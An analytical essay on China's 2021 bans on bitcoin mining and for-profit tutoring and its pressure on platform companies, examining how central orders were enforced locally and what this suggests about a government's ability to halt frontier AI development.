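# China's 2021 crackdowns on bitcoin mining, private tutoring and tech platforms, and what they show about halting frontier AI

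## What Beijing shut down or reined in between 2020 and 2023

Between November 2020 and July 2023, the Chinese government moved against three industries. It banned bitcoin mining, outlawed for-profit teaching of school subjects to children in grades 1 to 9, and put pressure on the country's largest internet companies, which faced fines, had to restructure and, in one case, abandoned a record share sale. The usual newspaper name for the episode, "the tech crackdown", is a little misleading because few people would count a tutoring centre as a technology company. The official reasons also differed. Officials said that mining wasted energy, that tutoring overburdened children, and that the internet companies had grown too large and powerful.

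Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, date a "Crackdown Era" in China's technology policy from 2020 to late 2022. They point out that economic growth had rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021, so the economy seemed strong enough to withstand heavy intervention.

### The three industries

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. Computers around the world jointly keep its ledger, and roughly every ten minutes one of them earns newly created bitcoin by adding the next batch of transactions. The winner is the first machine to guess a number that passes a mathematical test. Miners compete on how many guesses their machines make per second (the hash rate, which for the whole network is many exahashes, each a billion billion guesses) and on how little they pay for electricity. A large mine is therefore typically a warehouse of single-purpose machines near a cheap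 power source. The network adjusts the test's difficulty to the computing power taking part, so when one country's miners switch off, miners elsewhere earn more.

China had more bitcoin mining than any other country. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated its share of the world's hash rate at about three-quarters in September 2019 and a little under half in April 2021, just before the ban. According to Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), officials had concluded that bitcoin mining was a key factor behind rising coal demand in parts of the country, and they worried that it encouraged illicit and dangerous coal mines.

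Private tutoring meant paid classes after school, at weekends and in the holidays, much of it to prepare for the examinations that decide entry to senior secondary school and university. Parents paid because other parents did, and one family interviewed by Varsity, a student magazine in Hong Kong, spent about 60,000 yuan (some $9,300) a year. Estimates of the market's size vary widely. Varsity cites the consulting firm Oliver Wyman's figure of 800 billion yuan (about $124 billion) for 2019, while Zhou's *Why China cracked down on education* gives $70 billion. The Oliver Wyman figure probably overstates the business affected by the 2021 order, because it includes kindergarten and senior secondary pupils, and the order targeted only the nine compulsory grades. Before the order, the education ministry had more than 124,000 offline tutoring institutions for primary and middle school pupils on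 its books and 263 online ones, according to AsiaGlobal Online.

A platform company connects groups of users who need each other. Alibaba connects shops with buyers, Didi connects drivers with passengers, and Meituan connects restaurants with diners. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, connects borrowers with lenders. Each group comes because the other is already there, which tends to leave a few very large companies in each market. By the time of the crackdown, hundreds of millions of people were using Chinese platforms' recommendation feeds every day, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ant's planned listing would have been the largest in history. The China Project's *The tech crackdown is officially over* puts the biggest companies' loss in market value at more than a trillion dollars, while Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* puts it at "trillions". (Zhang's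 newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.)

### Who can order what

The Communist Party ranks above the state, and the most important orders come from the party or from both together. The Politburo, about two dozen of the party's most senior officials, sets priorities but does not license, inspect or fine anybody. The State Council is the cabinet, headed by the premier, and the ministries answer to it.

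A brief instruction from senior officials can be enough to make an industry retreat. On 21 May 2021 the State Council's financial stability committee met under Liu He, a vice-premier who also sat on the Politburo. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about liquidity, small banks and the exchange rate, and the instruction to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" takes up only part of one sentence. Three days later, Lau's *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown* (2021) described an exodus.

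The leadership used a more authoritative kind of document for Double Reduction, the policy that cut homework and banned for-profit academic tutoring. The general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued it jointly, as Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to ease burden on young students* (2021) reported that day. It took effect immediately, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *China Releases "Double Reduction" Policy in Education Sector* (2021).

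The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry under the cabinet, keeps a catalogue of industries the state encourages, restricts or wants to eliminate. In late 2021 it proposed moving crypto mining into the last group, where, according to South China Morning Post's *China puts cryptocurrency mining on industrial blacklist*, it would join industries such as disposable dinnerware manufacturing. The NDRC also has a say over electricity. Its September 2021 notice, summarised in Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), forbade generating companies to supply miners and made the ban on new mines part of how the state grades local governments on saving energy. The notice told officials to distinguish mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, and China Justice Observer adds that it prohibited mining under the guise of a data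 centre. Officials therefore had to tell mines from ordinary data centres, which are also full of chips and use a lot of power.

In June 2021, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, summoned banks and payment companies, which agreed to cut off funds for speculative crypto trading (*The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*, 2021). Its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, dated 15 September 2021, classed crypto trading, exchange and token sales as illegal financial activities and barred financial institutions from opening accounts, moving funds or writing insurance for them. Nine other bodies also signed the notice, including the police ministry, the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutor's office, so the agencies that would handle criminal cases had endorsed the policy in advance. Financial regulators,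 including the central bank, also oversaw Ant Group, which was eventually fined $984 million (Chen and Liu, *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*, 2023).

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion in April 2021. That same month, according to AsiaFundManagers, SAMR listed 12 companies for punishment over irregular mergers and gave 34 others a month to correct anticompetitive practices. Officials call this kind of supervised correction period "rectification".

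The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began as the regulator of online content and now also covers data security and algorithms. It can have websites and apps shut down. It investigated Didi over data security immediately after the company listed in New York. In July 2022 it fined Didi about $1.2 billion, which Reuters' *China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) described as the end of a year-long probe. Of these bodies, the CAC has dealt the most with AI companies.

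The education ministry had less reach over private business, and in June 2021 it created a department to extend that reach. The department's powers include setting standards for what tutors teach, limiting the length of classes and checking qualifications (Class Central, *New Regulations on After-School Tutoring in China*). Double Reduction then restricted the companies themselves. Existing providers of school-subject tutoring had to register as non-profits by the end of 2021, officials would license no new ones, and foreign investors could not hold shares in them (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *China launches education industry reforms*, 2021).

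Local governments did most of the closing. The central bank's notice gives each provincial government "overall responsibility" for crypto risks in its territory, and provinces acted against mining before the September notices. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes one region that set up a platform for the public to report miners and shortly afterwards proposed tough penalties. China Banking News lists Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan among the places where mines shut in 2021.

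### The order of events

| Date | What happened | Who acted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ant's listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong stops at the last minute; later in the month officials summon 27 internet companies | Financial regulators, then several agencies | Zhang |
| April 2021 | Alibaba receives a $2.8 billion antitrust fine | SAMR | The China Project |
| 21 May 2021 | Committee calls for action against bitcoin mining and trading | State Council | gov.cn |
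| July 2021 | Cybersecurity review of Didi begins just after its US listing | CAC | Carnegie Endowment |
| 24 July 2021 | Double Reduction takes effect | Party and State Council general offices | WilmerHale |
| August 2021 | Children's online gaming falls under a limit of three hours a week | Press and publication regulator | AsiaFundManagers |
| 15 September 2021 | Notice classes crypto trading as illegal financial activity | Central bank and nine other bodies | People's Bank of China |
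| 24 September 2021 | Notice bans new mines and cuts off miners' electricity | NDRC | Xinhua |
| January 2022 | Mining enters the list of industries to eliminate | NDRC | China Banking News |
| July 2022 | Didi receives its fine | CAC | Reuters |
| July 2023 | Ant and Tencent receive fines of more than $1 billion together | Financial regulators | Chen and Liu |

Sources differ on when the crackdown on platform companies ended. The Carnegie Endowment puts the end in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and the economy was slowing. In January 2023 a senior central bank official, Guo Shuqing, said that work on 14 platforms' financial businesses was coming to an end, and The China Project declared the crackdown over on that basis. Investors seem to have wanted more proof, as Alibaba and Tencent shares rose on the first trading day after the July fines, according to TechCentral's *Investors bet China's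 tech crackdown is over* (2023). The bans on mining and on for-profit academic tutoring stayed in force.

### Halts, redirections and four yardsticks

A halt stops an activity, while a redirection keeps the companies in business but changes what they do. The 2021 mining ban was meant as a halt, since it barred new mines in China and required existing ones to wind down. Double Reduction was a narrower halt. It removed for-profit companies from tutoring in school subjects but left non-profit providers and classes in arts and sports.

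Alibaba, Ant and Didi stayed in business. Didi could not register new users for about a year and a half, but its existing passengers kept ordering cars. Analysts at MERICS, a German research institute on China, argued in *End of tech crackdown + Covid policy + Diplomatic repackaging* that the authorities were dropping punitive measures while setting up continuous control over the companies. The Wire China groups online tutoring with mobile gaming as industries "banned out of existence or frozen in place", which blurs an important difference, since Tencent sold games throughout. Alibaba's fine is weak evidence about whether the Chinese state could stop AI development.

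A halt can be judged by its speed, depth, durability and cost. Speed is the time from the public order until most of the visible activity has stopped. Depth is the share of the activity that actually ends, after accounting for whatever continues out of sight. Durability is how long the stop lasts, both on paper and in practice, which can differ. *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* shows that the central bank was still working from the 2021 notice years later, but not how many people were obeying it. Cost is what the country gives up, such as jobs, tax revenue, investment and market value.

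VoxChina's *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* found that job advertisements in education fell sharply right after July 2021. This is good evidence that the ban took effect quickly, and it is also evidence of the cost to teachers. It is poor evidence of how much tutoring stopped, because job advertisements don't capture tutors who began teaching in pupils' homes.

### What halting frontier AI would mean

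Frontier AI means the most capable general AI of the day and the work of building it. A government that wanted to halt it would have to choose what to stop.

A government trying to halt frontier AI could stop large training runs, the computations that produce new models, which often take weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Like bitcoin mines, these runs need physical equipment and a lot of electricity. Companies could still sell their existing models and run small experiments. Alternatively, the government could allow training but block new releases, which is closer to how regulators treated the platforms. Capabilities would then keep growing inside the laboratories. The broadest option would be to stop research itself, including work on better training methods that a handful of people can do with modest equipment. In that respect, research is more like tutoring than mining, because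 it depends mainly on what people know.

Most of the prominent calls of 2026 ask for something milder than any of these. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and that they did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, signed but called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for coordination on the grounds that no single actor is willing to stop alone, in a comment that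 appears in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei has an interest here, since a pause would bind his own company, but the worry about China is widely shared. It depends partly on whether the Chinese government could hold its own developers to an agreement and would accept the consequences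 of doing so. Amodei's third step could work only if both were true.

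## How a central order is turned into local enforcement

Beijing had tried to shrink both bitcoin mining and private tutoring before 2021, but both industries carried on. The same ministries, provinces and counties that had achieved little under the earlier orders closed mines and tutoring centres in 2021. The orders, or the pressure behind them, must have changed.

### From a signal to a closed site

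The process usually starts with a signal from a very senior official, such as the few words on bitcoin from Liu He's committee. Local officials take such hints seriously because of how they make their careers. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020), Zhou, a Stanford sociologist who spent a decade studying Chinese local government, describes a system of "upward accountability". Officials' prospects lie in the hands of their immediate superiors, and no stable body of rules protects officials who displease them. (This is not the Zhou of *Why China cracked down on education*.)

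Ministries then turn the signal into a document, and several of them sign it if the matter is large. A Chinese ministry has the same rank as a province, so it can't simply give a governor orders, and ministries can't give orders to each other. A joint notice, like the one on crypto trading in September 2021, gets around this.

A local official also needs to know what counts as success. "Guide the industry towards the exit" leaves room for argument, but officials can check whether a mine still has power by reading its electricity meter. A useful target has a deadline too. Targets often get stricter as they pass down through the levels of government. A province with a December deadline might give its cities until October, and the cities might give their counties until August. Officials call this *cengceng jiama*, roughly "adding more at every level".

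Campaign-style enforcement is a short, intense drive in which superiors judge officials at every level by one priority and move staff to it from other work. Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* gives an example from the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The province where he was doing fieldwork sent its own officials to every township in the areas around Beijing to keep order, and the county sent officials into every village. This lasted several months, and the officials presumably put their normal work on hold.

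Leaders can't assume that reports from below are accurate. In the interview, Zhou calls collusion among local officials pervasive. They show loyalty on paper, adapt the policy in practice and hide the difference together, often with their superiors' knowledge. Visiting inspectors and tip-off lines help because neither depends on the county's own account. Inner Mongolia's platform for reporting miners was meant to let a resident who heard fans running all night in a warehouse tell the regional government directly.

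At this point officials tend to do too much, because missing the target can end a career and closing a few extra businesses seldom does. Campaigns against air pollution have halted factories that met the standards, closed small restaurants and taken stoves out of people's homes. The Qing emperor Qianlong complained of the same habit in the eighteenth century, saying that if he was strict in a case or two that called for it, his officials would "all scurry to be strict".

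One of Hungli's campaigns, which Zhou retells from the historian Philip Kuhn's book *Soulstealers*, also shows what happens when leaders and local officials don't trust each other's information. In March 1768 rumours spread in southern China that travelling strangers were stealing people's souls by sorcery. Local officials correctly judged that these were isolated incidents, and many kept quiet. The emperor thought the rumours disguised a rebellion that the silent officials were covering up, and he ordered a hunt for the ringleaders. Officials who had judged the incidents correctly set aside that judgement and looked for plotters. By November it was clear there was no rebellion, so he called off the campaign and punished some senior officials as scapegoats.

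Modern campaigns can also end because of their side effects. Zhou argues that officials use them to settle scores and pursue their own interests, which pushes the leaders back towards ordinary administration. Other officials avoid making decisions because any decision looks risky, and this has the same effect.

### Three theories of Chinese enforcement

Many orders never lead to a campaign. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg offered an explanation in their 1988 study of energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam. Brødsgaard traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to this study. They argued that below the very top leaders, authority is split among many bodies, none of which can force the others to act. A policy moves ahead when enough of them agree, and each wants something in return, so the policy changes as they bargain. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and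 Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) extended the discussion beyond energy with papers from a 1988 conference.

The theory of fragmented authoritarianism may be out of date. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021), an article for the Japan Forum on International Relations, contrasts Deng Xiaoping's reforms, which proceeded by trial and error and left localities a good deal of autonomy, with Xi Jinping's, which the party centre coordinates much more closely. A 2018 reorganisation also concentrated control over finance, competition and data in fewer agencies. Some scholars want to replace the theory.

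Zhou's theory is about how leaders overcome this kind of resistance. He thinks China alternates between two ways of governing, ordinary administration and campaigns. Ordinary administration works through rules and departments, but the country is so large and the chain of command so long that information gets lost and officials drift from what the leaders want. A campaign temporarily suspends this routine. Leaders launch one when a crisis overwhelms the routine or exposes its failings, or when they change course and the bureaucracy is slow to follow. The 2021 bans seem to fit the last case best.

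Feng reviews Chinese research on the same question in *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward*. Campaigns can make up for the weaknesses of ordinary policy where a task such as cleaning the air conflicts with growth targets. Local governments faced a similar problem with mining. But campaigns can't last, because they take attention from everything else, and Zhou adds that they lose force if leaders use them too often.

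Ouyang (2014) disputes part of this in *论基层运动型治理*, an essay on local government campaigns. Ouyang argues that officials at the lowest levels of government regularly use campaigns alongside the ordinary bureaucracy to complete the tasks their superiors care about. On that view, local campaigns needn't stop when the national one does.

In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang tries to explain why Chinese regulation swings so far between lax and harsh. In her account, the top leaders are very powerful but are generalists with little time. Regulators know more, but they avoid upsetting a successful industry while the leaders want growth. Companies lobby and exploit gaps between agencies, and censorship muffles public complaints. Problems therefore build up until a crisis reaches the top. The leaders then intervene, and every regulator hurries to look tough.

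Chinese courts rarely restrain regulators. In June 2021 an American judge threw out federal and state antitrust suits against Facebook, whereas Alibaba thanked Chinese regulators for its record fine. Zhang sees the same pattern in Wuhan at the start of the Covid pandemic, when local officials suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks and the national leadership then imposed drastic lockdowns.

Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) calls this the "dynamic pyramid model", whose three parts are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Yeo's review of the book describes a cycle in which centralised power makes enforcement erratic, erratic enforcement damages confidence in the market, and the party then treats the damage as a reason to intervene again. Yeo also highlights Zhang's finding that rivalries inside SAMR continued to weaken it after the 2018 reorganisation, so Zhang's theory includes some fragmented authority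 too.

The theories lead to different expectations about an order from Beijing:

| Theory | Speed | Overshoot | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberthal and Oksenberg: fragmented authority | Slow, because agencies and provinces bargain first | Rare, since bargaining waters the order down | The order weakens before or during enforcement, so there is little to reverse |
| Zhou: campaigns | Fast once the leaders mobilise officials | Common, because officials go further than their superiors asked | Likely, as costs rise and administration returns to routine |
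| Zhang: dynamic pyramid | Late to start, then very fast | Common, because courts seldom stop an agency | Likely, followed in time by another round of tightening |

### The orders that failed in 2018 and 2019

In January 2018 a group of agencies led by the central bank and responsible for risks in online finance asked local governments to guide bitcoin miners towards an "orderly exit". The group suggested using electricity prices, land, taxes and environmental rules. It asked for monthly progress reports but set no deadline for the mines to close.

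The mines mostly stayed open. Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger (2018), in *The Looming Threat of China*, found that mining pools with managers in China controlled 74 percent of bitcoin's hash rate later that year. Miners in a pool combine their machines and share the winnings, but they can be anywhere, so this figure is only a rough guide to mining inside the country. The Cambridge estimate for September 2019, also about three-quarters, is better evidence because it is about where the machines were.

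Fragmented authority explains this failure well. The financial officials who wanted the mines gone didn't run the power stations, the land offices or the provinces. Sichuan's dams produce more electricity in the rainy season than the province can easily sell, and a mine will buy it day and night. A county that lost its mine lost a customer and a taxpayer, and the monthly report brought it nothing in return. Crypto exchanges, by contrast, need bank accounts, which financial regulators can close. Kaiser and colleagues describe years of ambiguous policy on bitcoin that ended in 2017 with firm rules for exchanges.

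In April 2019 the NDRC tried another route. It released a draft catalogue of industries for comment, with bitcoin mining among those to eliminate. The final version in November left mining out. Perhaps provinces and companies objected during the consultation, as Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory would suggest. However, Xi had praised blockchain technology at a Politburo session in late October, and officials may have removed the entry because it now looked out of step with him. The timing fits both explanations, but the second would make the retreat evidence of hierarchy.

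Governments elsewhere have backed down in similar ways. Platt, Ojeka and colleagues write in *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2023) that measures to make cryptocurrency more sustainable have mostly failed, and that governments abandoned some of them for fear of harming innovation.

The tutoring measures are a harder case for the theories because they included a real campaign. In February 2018 the education ministry and three other departments ordered inspections of tutoring centres and set a timetable. In August the State Council's general office added national standards, which required centres to provide at least three square metres of floor space per pupil, end classes by 8.30 pm and collect no more than three months' fees in advance. The ministry reported that almost 99 percent of the centres with faults had corrected them by the end of the year. Rules for online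 tutoring followed in July 2019.

The market still grew. Revenue at New Oriental, one of the two largest chains, rose from about $2.4 billion in the year ending May 2018 to about $3.6 billion in the year ending May 2020, though this included other kinds of teaching. Investors put billions of dollars into online tutoring companies during 2020.

The campaign probably achieved much of what its organisers had asked for. Officials had to find unsafe rooms, missing licences and unqualified teachers, and a centre that fixed those problems could keep selling lessons. The big chains may even have gained, since they could meet the standards more easily than small operators. Some of the 99 percent may also be compliance only on paper, because local officials had a stake in the figures they reported. Zhou's theory helps explain how officials come to hit a target, but it is little help in judging whether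 the target would shrink the industry.

### What changed in 2021

By 2021 the leaders wanted tutoring companies to stop making a profit from school subjects, not just to be better run. An inspector can check this against a company's registration. It was equally simple to check whether a miner's electricity had been cut off. The new rules gave tutoring companies until the end of 2021 to comply, and Double Reduction called for effective relief for families within one year and marked results within three.

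Double Reduction also had stronger political backing than the 2018 tutoring standards, and provincial party secretaries would have recognized this. Xi chaired the meeting of the party's reform commission that approved it on 21 May 2021, the same day that Liu's committee called for action on bitcoin. The State Council's general office had issued the 2018 standards without the party's general office.

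Local governments also had less reason to protect these businesses. In 2018 a county that protected a mine kept the revenue and risked very little. Once mining counted in the energy grades, tolerating a mine could harm an official's career. Inner Mongolia, which had already missed its energy targets, began closing mines before the national order. Tutoring companies lost local protection because no city could license a new one, however much it valued the jobs.

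These changes happened at the same time, and two industries are too few to show which mattered most. For mining, the most likely answer is the local incentive, since the 2018 instruction already had monthly reporting and a senior sponsor but no penalty for counties that disobeyed. For tutoring, it was probably the choice of target, because the 2018 campaign had inspections and deadlines but left the business intact. Enforcement still varied by place in 2021, enough for researchers to build an index of how strictly each city applied the tutoring rules.

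### Design or improvisation

The main objection to these theories is that the leaders may have had no plan and simply reacted to events as they came, such as rising demand for coal, a speech by Alibaba's founder Jack Ma that offended senior officials, and Didi's listing in New York. Zhang's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because it allows for lax enforcement, harsh enforcement and then easing but gives no timetable, so it is hard to think of a year that would contradict it.

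Zhou and Zhang can reasonably reply that neither of them describes a plan. Leaders who improvise still have to work through officials who fear their superiors and hold back bad news, so their improvisations end up similar. Zhang even makes improvisation part of the theory, following the political scientists Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, who trace the party's flexible policymaking to its years of guerrilla war.

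Zhang's draft of *Agility Over Stability*, dated 28 July 2021, already describes policy that "fluctuates between very lax and very harsh enforcement". That was four days after Double Reduction and about a year before the government began to ease its pressure on the platforms, so Zhang didn't come up with the idea of a swing afterwards to explain the easing. But an investor couldn't have used the theory to predict when the easing would come.

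The same gap matters for AI. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist about *High Wire*, Zhang says that Chinese regulation goes through "repeated cycles of policy easing and tightening", and the interviewer notes that regulators have so far been fairly lax with AI. Yang and Zhang's *China scaling AI like platform company* (2026) describes a government that organises markets so that firms compete hard and build up the country's capabilities. AI regulation seems to be in the easing phase of the cycle.

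*High Wire* suggests that American caution about regulating AI will encourage China to hold back on regulation too, to avoid losing ground. Yeo doubts this because Xi stresses cybersecurity and the CAC tightly controls online content. Yeo thinks it is still unclear what conditions would lead to a sudden tightening.

The bans on mining and for-profit tutoring do not fit the idea of a cycle well, because they outlasted the pressure on the platforms. Zhou's distinction between campaigns and routine enforcement helps explain this, since a campaign can end while its rules remain law. Officials then have to enforce those rules with their ordinary budgets, alongside their other duties, and miners and tutors can quietly return without any change in the law.

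## Bitcoin mining: the 2021 shutdown and the return of hidden mining

In the summer of 2021, provincial officials closed most of China's visible bitcoin mines in about five weeks. In the standard dataset on the industry, the country's share of the world's hash rate was zero for July and August, then above a fifth for September as mining quietly returned. Mines in China today probably do more computing than they did before the ban, though they seem to use less electricity.

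### Province by province

The cabinet committee's statement of 21 May 2021 was the State Council's first to target mining companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The statement included no deadline or instructions for carrying it out, and the provinces worked those out themselves.

Inner Mongolia was already closing mines when the committee met, and it had the strongest reasons to hurry. Its mines accounted for around 8 percent of the world's hash rate and ran largely on coal.

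On 9 June Qinghai ordered its bitcoin mines to close. The same day, officials in Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told an industrial park in the Zhundong coal region to switch off its bitcoin mines. Yunnan also acted that month.

Miners had the most reason to hope for an exception in Sichuan, because its mines ran on hydropower that might otherwise have gone to waste. On 18 June the province's planning commission and energy administration issued a notice about 26 suspected mines. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) reported an order to close all 26, while China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that officials would close them only after confirming that they were mines. Either way, Bitcoin's price fell more than 10 percent the following Monday, to about half its April record, and the network's hash rate reached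 its low within ten days of the notice.

Coal was probably not the only motive, since officials also closed hydropowered mines in Sichuan when they could have let them run through the rainy season. The committee that started the campaign dealt with financial risk, and its members disliked bitcoin trading regardless of how the mines were powered.

The NDRC and ten other bodies issued a national notice on mining, dated 3 September and published on 24 September, when most large mines had already been shut for three months. It made permanent the measures that provinces had improvised. Existing mines were to be phased out on a timetable. Some local governments had been giving tax breaks and cheap power to mines that called themselves blockchain data centres, so officials had to search big-data parks and high-tech zones for hidden mines. Xinhua reported that the notice also barred any fiscal or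 financial support for new projects.

Chinese courts have since refused to enforce mining contracts. An investor whose partner runs off with the machines can't expect a judge to get them back, so mining has become riskier even for people inspectors never visit.

Enforcement continued into the winter. Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reported that in November an NDRC spokeswoman said the commission would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organisations that mined. (This Ouyang is a China Daily reporter, not the author of the 2014 essay on local campaigns.) State-owned organisations were an awkward target because officials were looking for mines inside the state itself. Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) described miners who posed as data researchers and storage facilities. It also reported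 that the party had expelled Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, for supporting mining companies and taking bribes. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023. Guizhou and Sichuan also stepped up their checks in November 2021, according to Global Times' *Local authorities in China crack down on virtual currency mining* (2021).

The rules even reached cities with little mining. In 2022 Shanghai's economy and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to search its premises, including its customers' machines, and to sign, by 25 June, a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

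### Cutting off the power

Electricity is nearly all the cost of running mining machines. To shut them down, officials therefore needed only a list of large electricity customers and the cooperation of the power companies, most of which belong to the state. They didn't need to find anyone's bitcoin, seize equipment or understand the software. The machines can't run without power, so the closures took days once a province had decided on them.

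However, owners kept their machines after the power was cut. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* that bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation. Owners in Sichuan couldn't switch them to graphics or scientific computing, as owners of general-purpose chips could, so they could only sell them, hide them or send them elsewhere.

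Sending the machines abroad was practical because a mine needs little besides power. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) attributes the industry's mobility to machines that fit in containers, small workforces, and sites that don't always need a connection to the public grid. Miners in China were also used to moving, and many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each year for the rainy season and then back again. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the wet season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The 2021 closures interrupted this migration, with both Xinjiang and Sichuan shutting mines.

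The ban also made mining abroad more profitable, because fewer machines now shared the same payout. If 46 percent of the world's hash rate vanished, each remaining machine's share of the reward would rise by about 85 percent (1/0.54 ≈ 1.85) once the difficulty of the test had adjusted. On 3 July 2021 the difficulty fell by about 28 percent, then the largest cut in bitcoin's history. Anyone with spare electricity in Texas or Kazakhstan now had a good reason to run second-hand Chinese machines.

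The move still took time. Ju and colleagues compared bitcoin before and after the ban with Ethereum, a rival network whose miners then used general-purpose chips. They measured how evenly the work of adding blocks was spread using Shannon entropy, which is higher when many participants have similar shares. Bitcoin's entropy dropped by around 0.21 bits, from about 3.7, relative to Ethereum's, and took more than six months to recover. They explain this by saying that single-purpose machines are harder to redeploy. The result fits that explanation, but a comparison of two networks can't rule out that other differences between them were responsible. They also date the ban to 15 May, several days before the committee met and weeks before most provinces closed any mines.

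### Testing the zero

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where bitcoin mining happens. Its estimates showed China's share falling well before the ban, to 46 percent in April 2021 according to Rauchs and to about 44 percent in the next edition. Its estimate for July and August was zero.

Journalists reasonably took that at face value. In October 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had effectively eliminated bitcoin mining in China. But data published in May 2022 in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) showed that China had 30.47 EH/s of computing power in September 2021, or 22.29 percent of the global total. In January 2022 its share was 21.11 percent, behind only the United States.

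The Cambridge researchers noted that nobody could have found sites and power for that many machines in a month. They suspected that Chinese miners had been running all along behind foreign IP addresses and had later stopped hiding their location. Their published figures allow a rough check of this explanation.

The check works because the network's total hash rate and the country shares come from different data. Blocks arrive faster when more machines are guessing, so anyone can estimate the total without knowing who the miners are. The country shares come from internet addresses. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few mining pools group their customers' addresses by country and pass on the totals. A miner who connects through a proxy, a relay computer in another country, appears to be in that country, but the miner's guesses still count towards the network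 total.

Dividing a country's hash rate by its share of the network gives the network's total hash rate. In August the United States had 42.74 EH/s, or 35.40 percent of the total, so the total was about 120.7 EH/s. The figures for Russia and Canada give the same result. In September China had 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29 percent, so the total was about 136.7 EH/s.

| EH/s | August 2021 | September 2021 | Change |
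|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 120.7 | 136.7 | +16.0 |
| Reported in China | 0 | 30.5 | +30.5 |
| Reported elsewhere | 120.7 | 106.2 | −14.5 |

Of the 30.5 EH/s of Chinese mining in September, 14.5 EH/s most likely came from machines that were already running in August but were recorded as foreign. The whole network grew by only 16 EH/s between the two months, so all 30.5 EH/s could have been new only if miners elsewhere were shutting down.

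This estimate assumes, among other things, that real mining outside China did not shrink in September. That seems safe, because mining in Kazakhstan was still rising that month and mining in the United States grew from 42.74 EH/s in August to 70.97 in January. If foreign mining grew, more of the Chinese total must have been running already, so 14.5 EH/s is a minimum. The maximum is the full 30.5 EH/s, which would mean that nobody in China switched on any more machines in September.

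The second assumption, that the sample represents the whole network, is weaker. The pools that share data covered about 34 percent of the network in the summer and 38 percent in the autumn, so the 30.47 EH/s is an extrapolation from roughly 12 EH/s measured in those pools. If Chinese miners moved in September from a pool outside the sample to one inside it, the reported figure would jump without any new machines or new labels. Those miners would still have been running in August, so the zero reported for that month would still be wrong, but the size of the error would change.

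Given those cautions, roughly 14 to 30 EH/s was probably still running in China during the two months when its reported share was zero. China had around 70 EH/s before the ban, if the network in April was about as large as the 149 EH/s that the American figures imply for January. The closures would then have stopped somewhere from just over half to four-fifths of Chinese mining by August. By January 2022 China's 21.11 percent share was about 40 EH/s, more than half of the pre-ban amount.

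The speed of the shutdown is much less doubtful. The network's hash rate bottomed at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, 37 days after the committee met. Single-day readings are noisy, because they depend on how many blocks are found that day, and the June average was about twice as high. But the fall was far too large to be chance, and no other country was shutting mines on that scale. The whole network's hash rate had almost recovered by 21 December, when it reached 193.64 EH/s, and it set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022.

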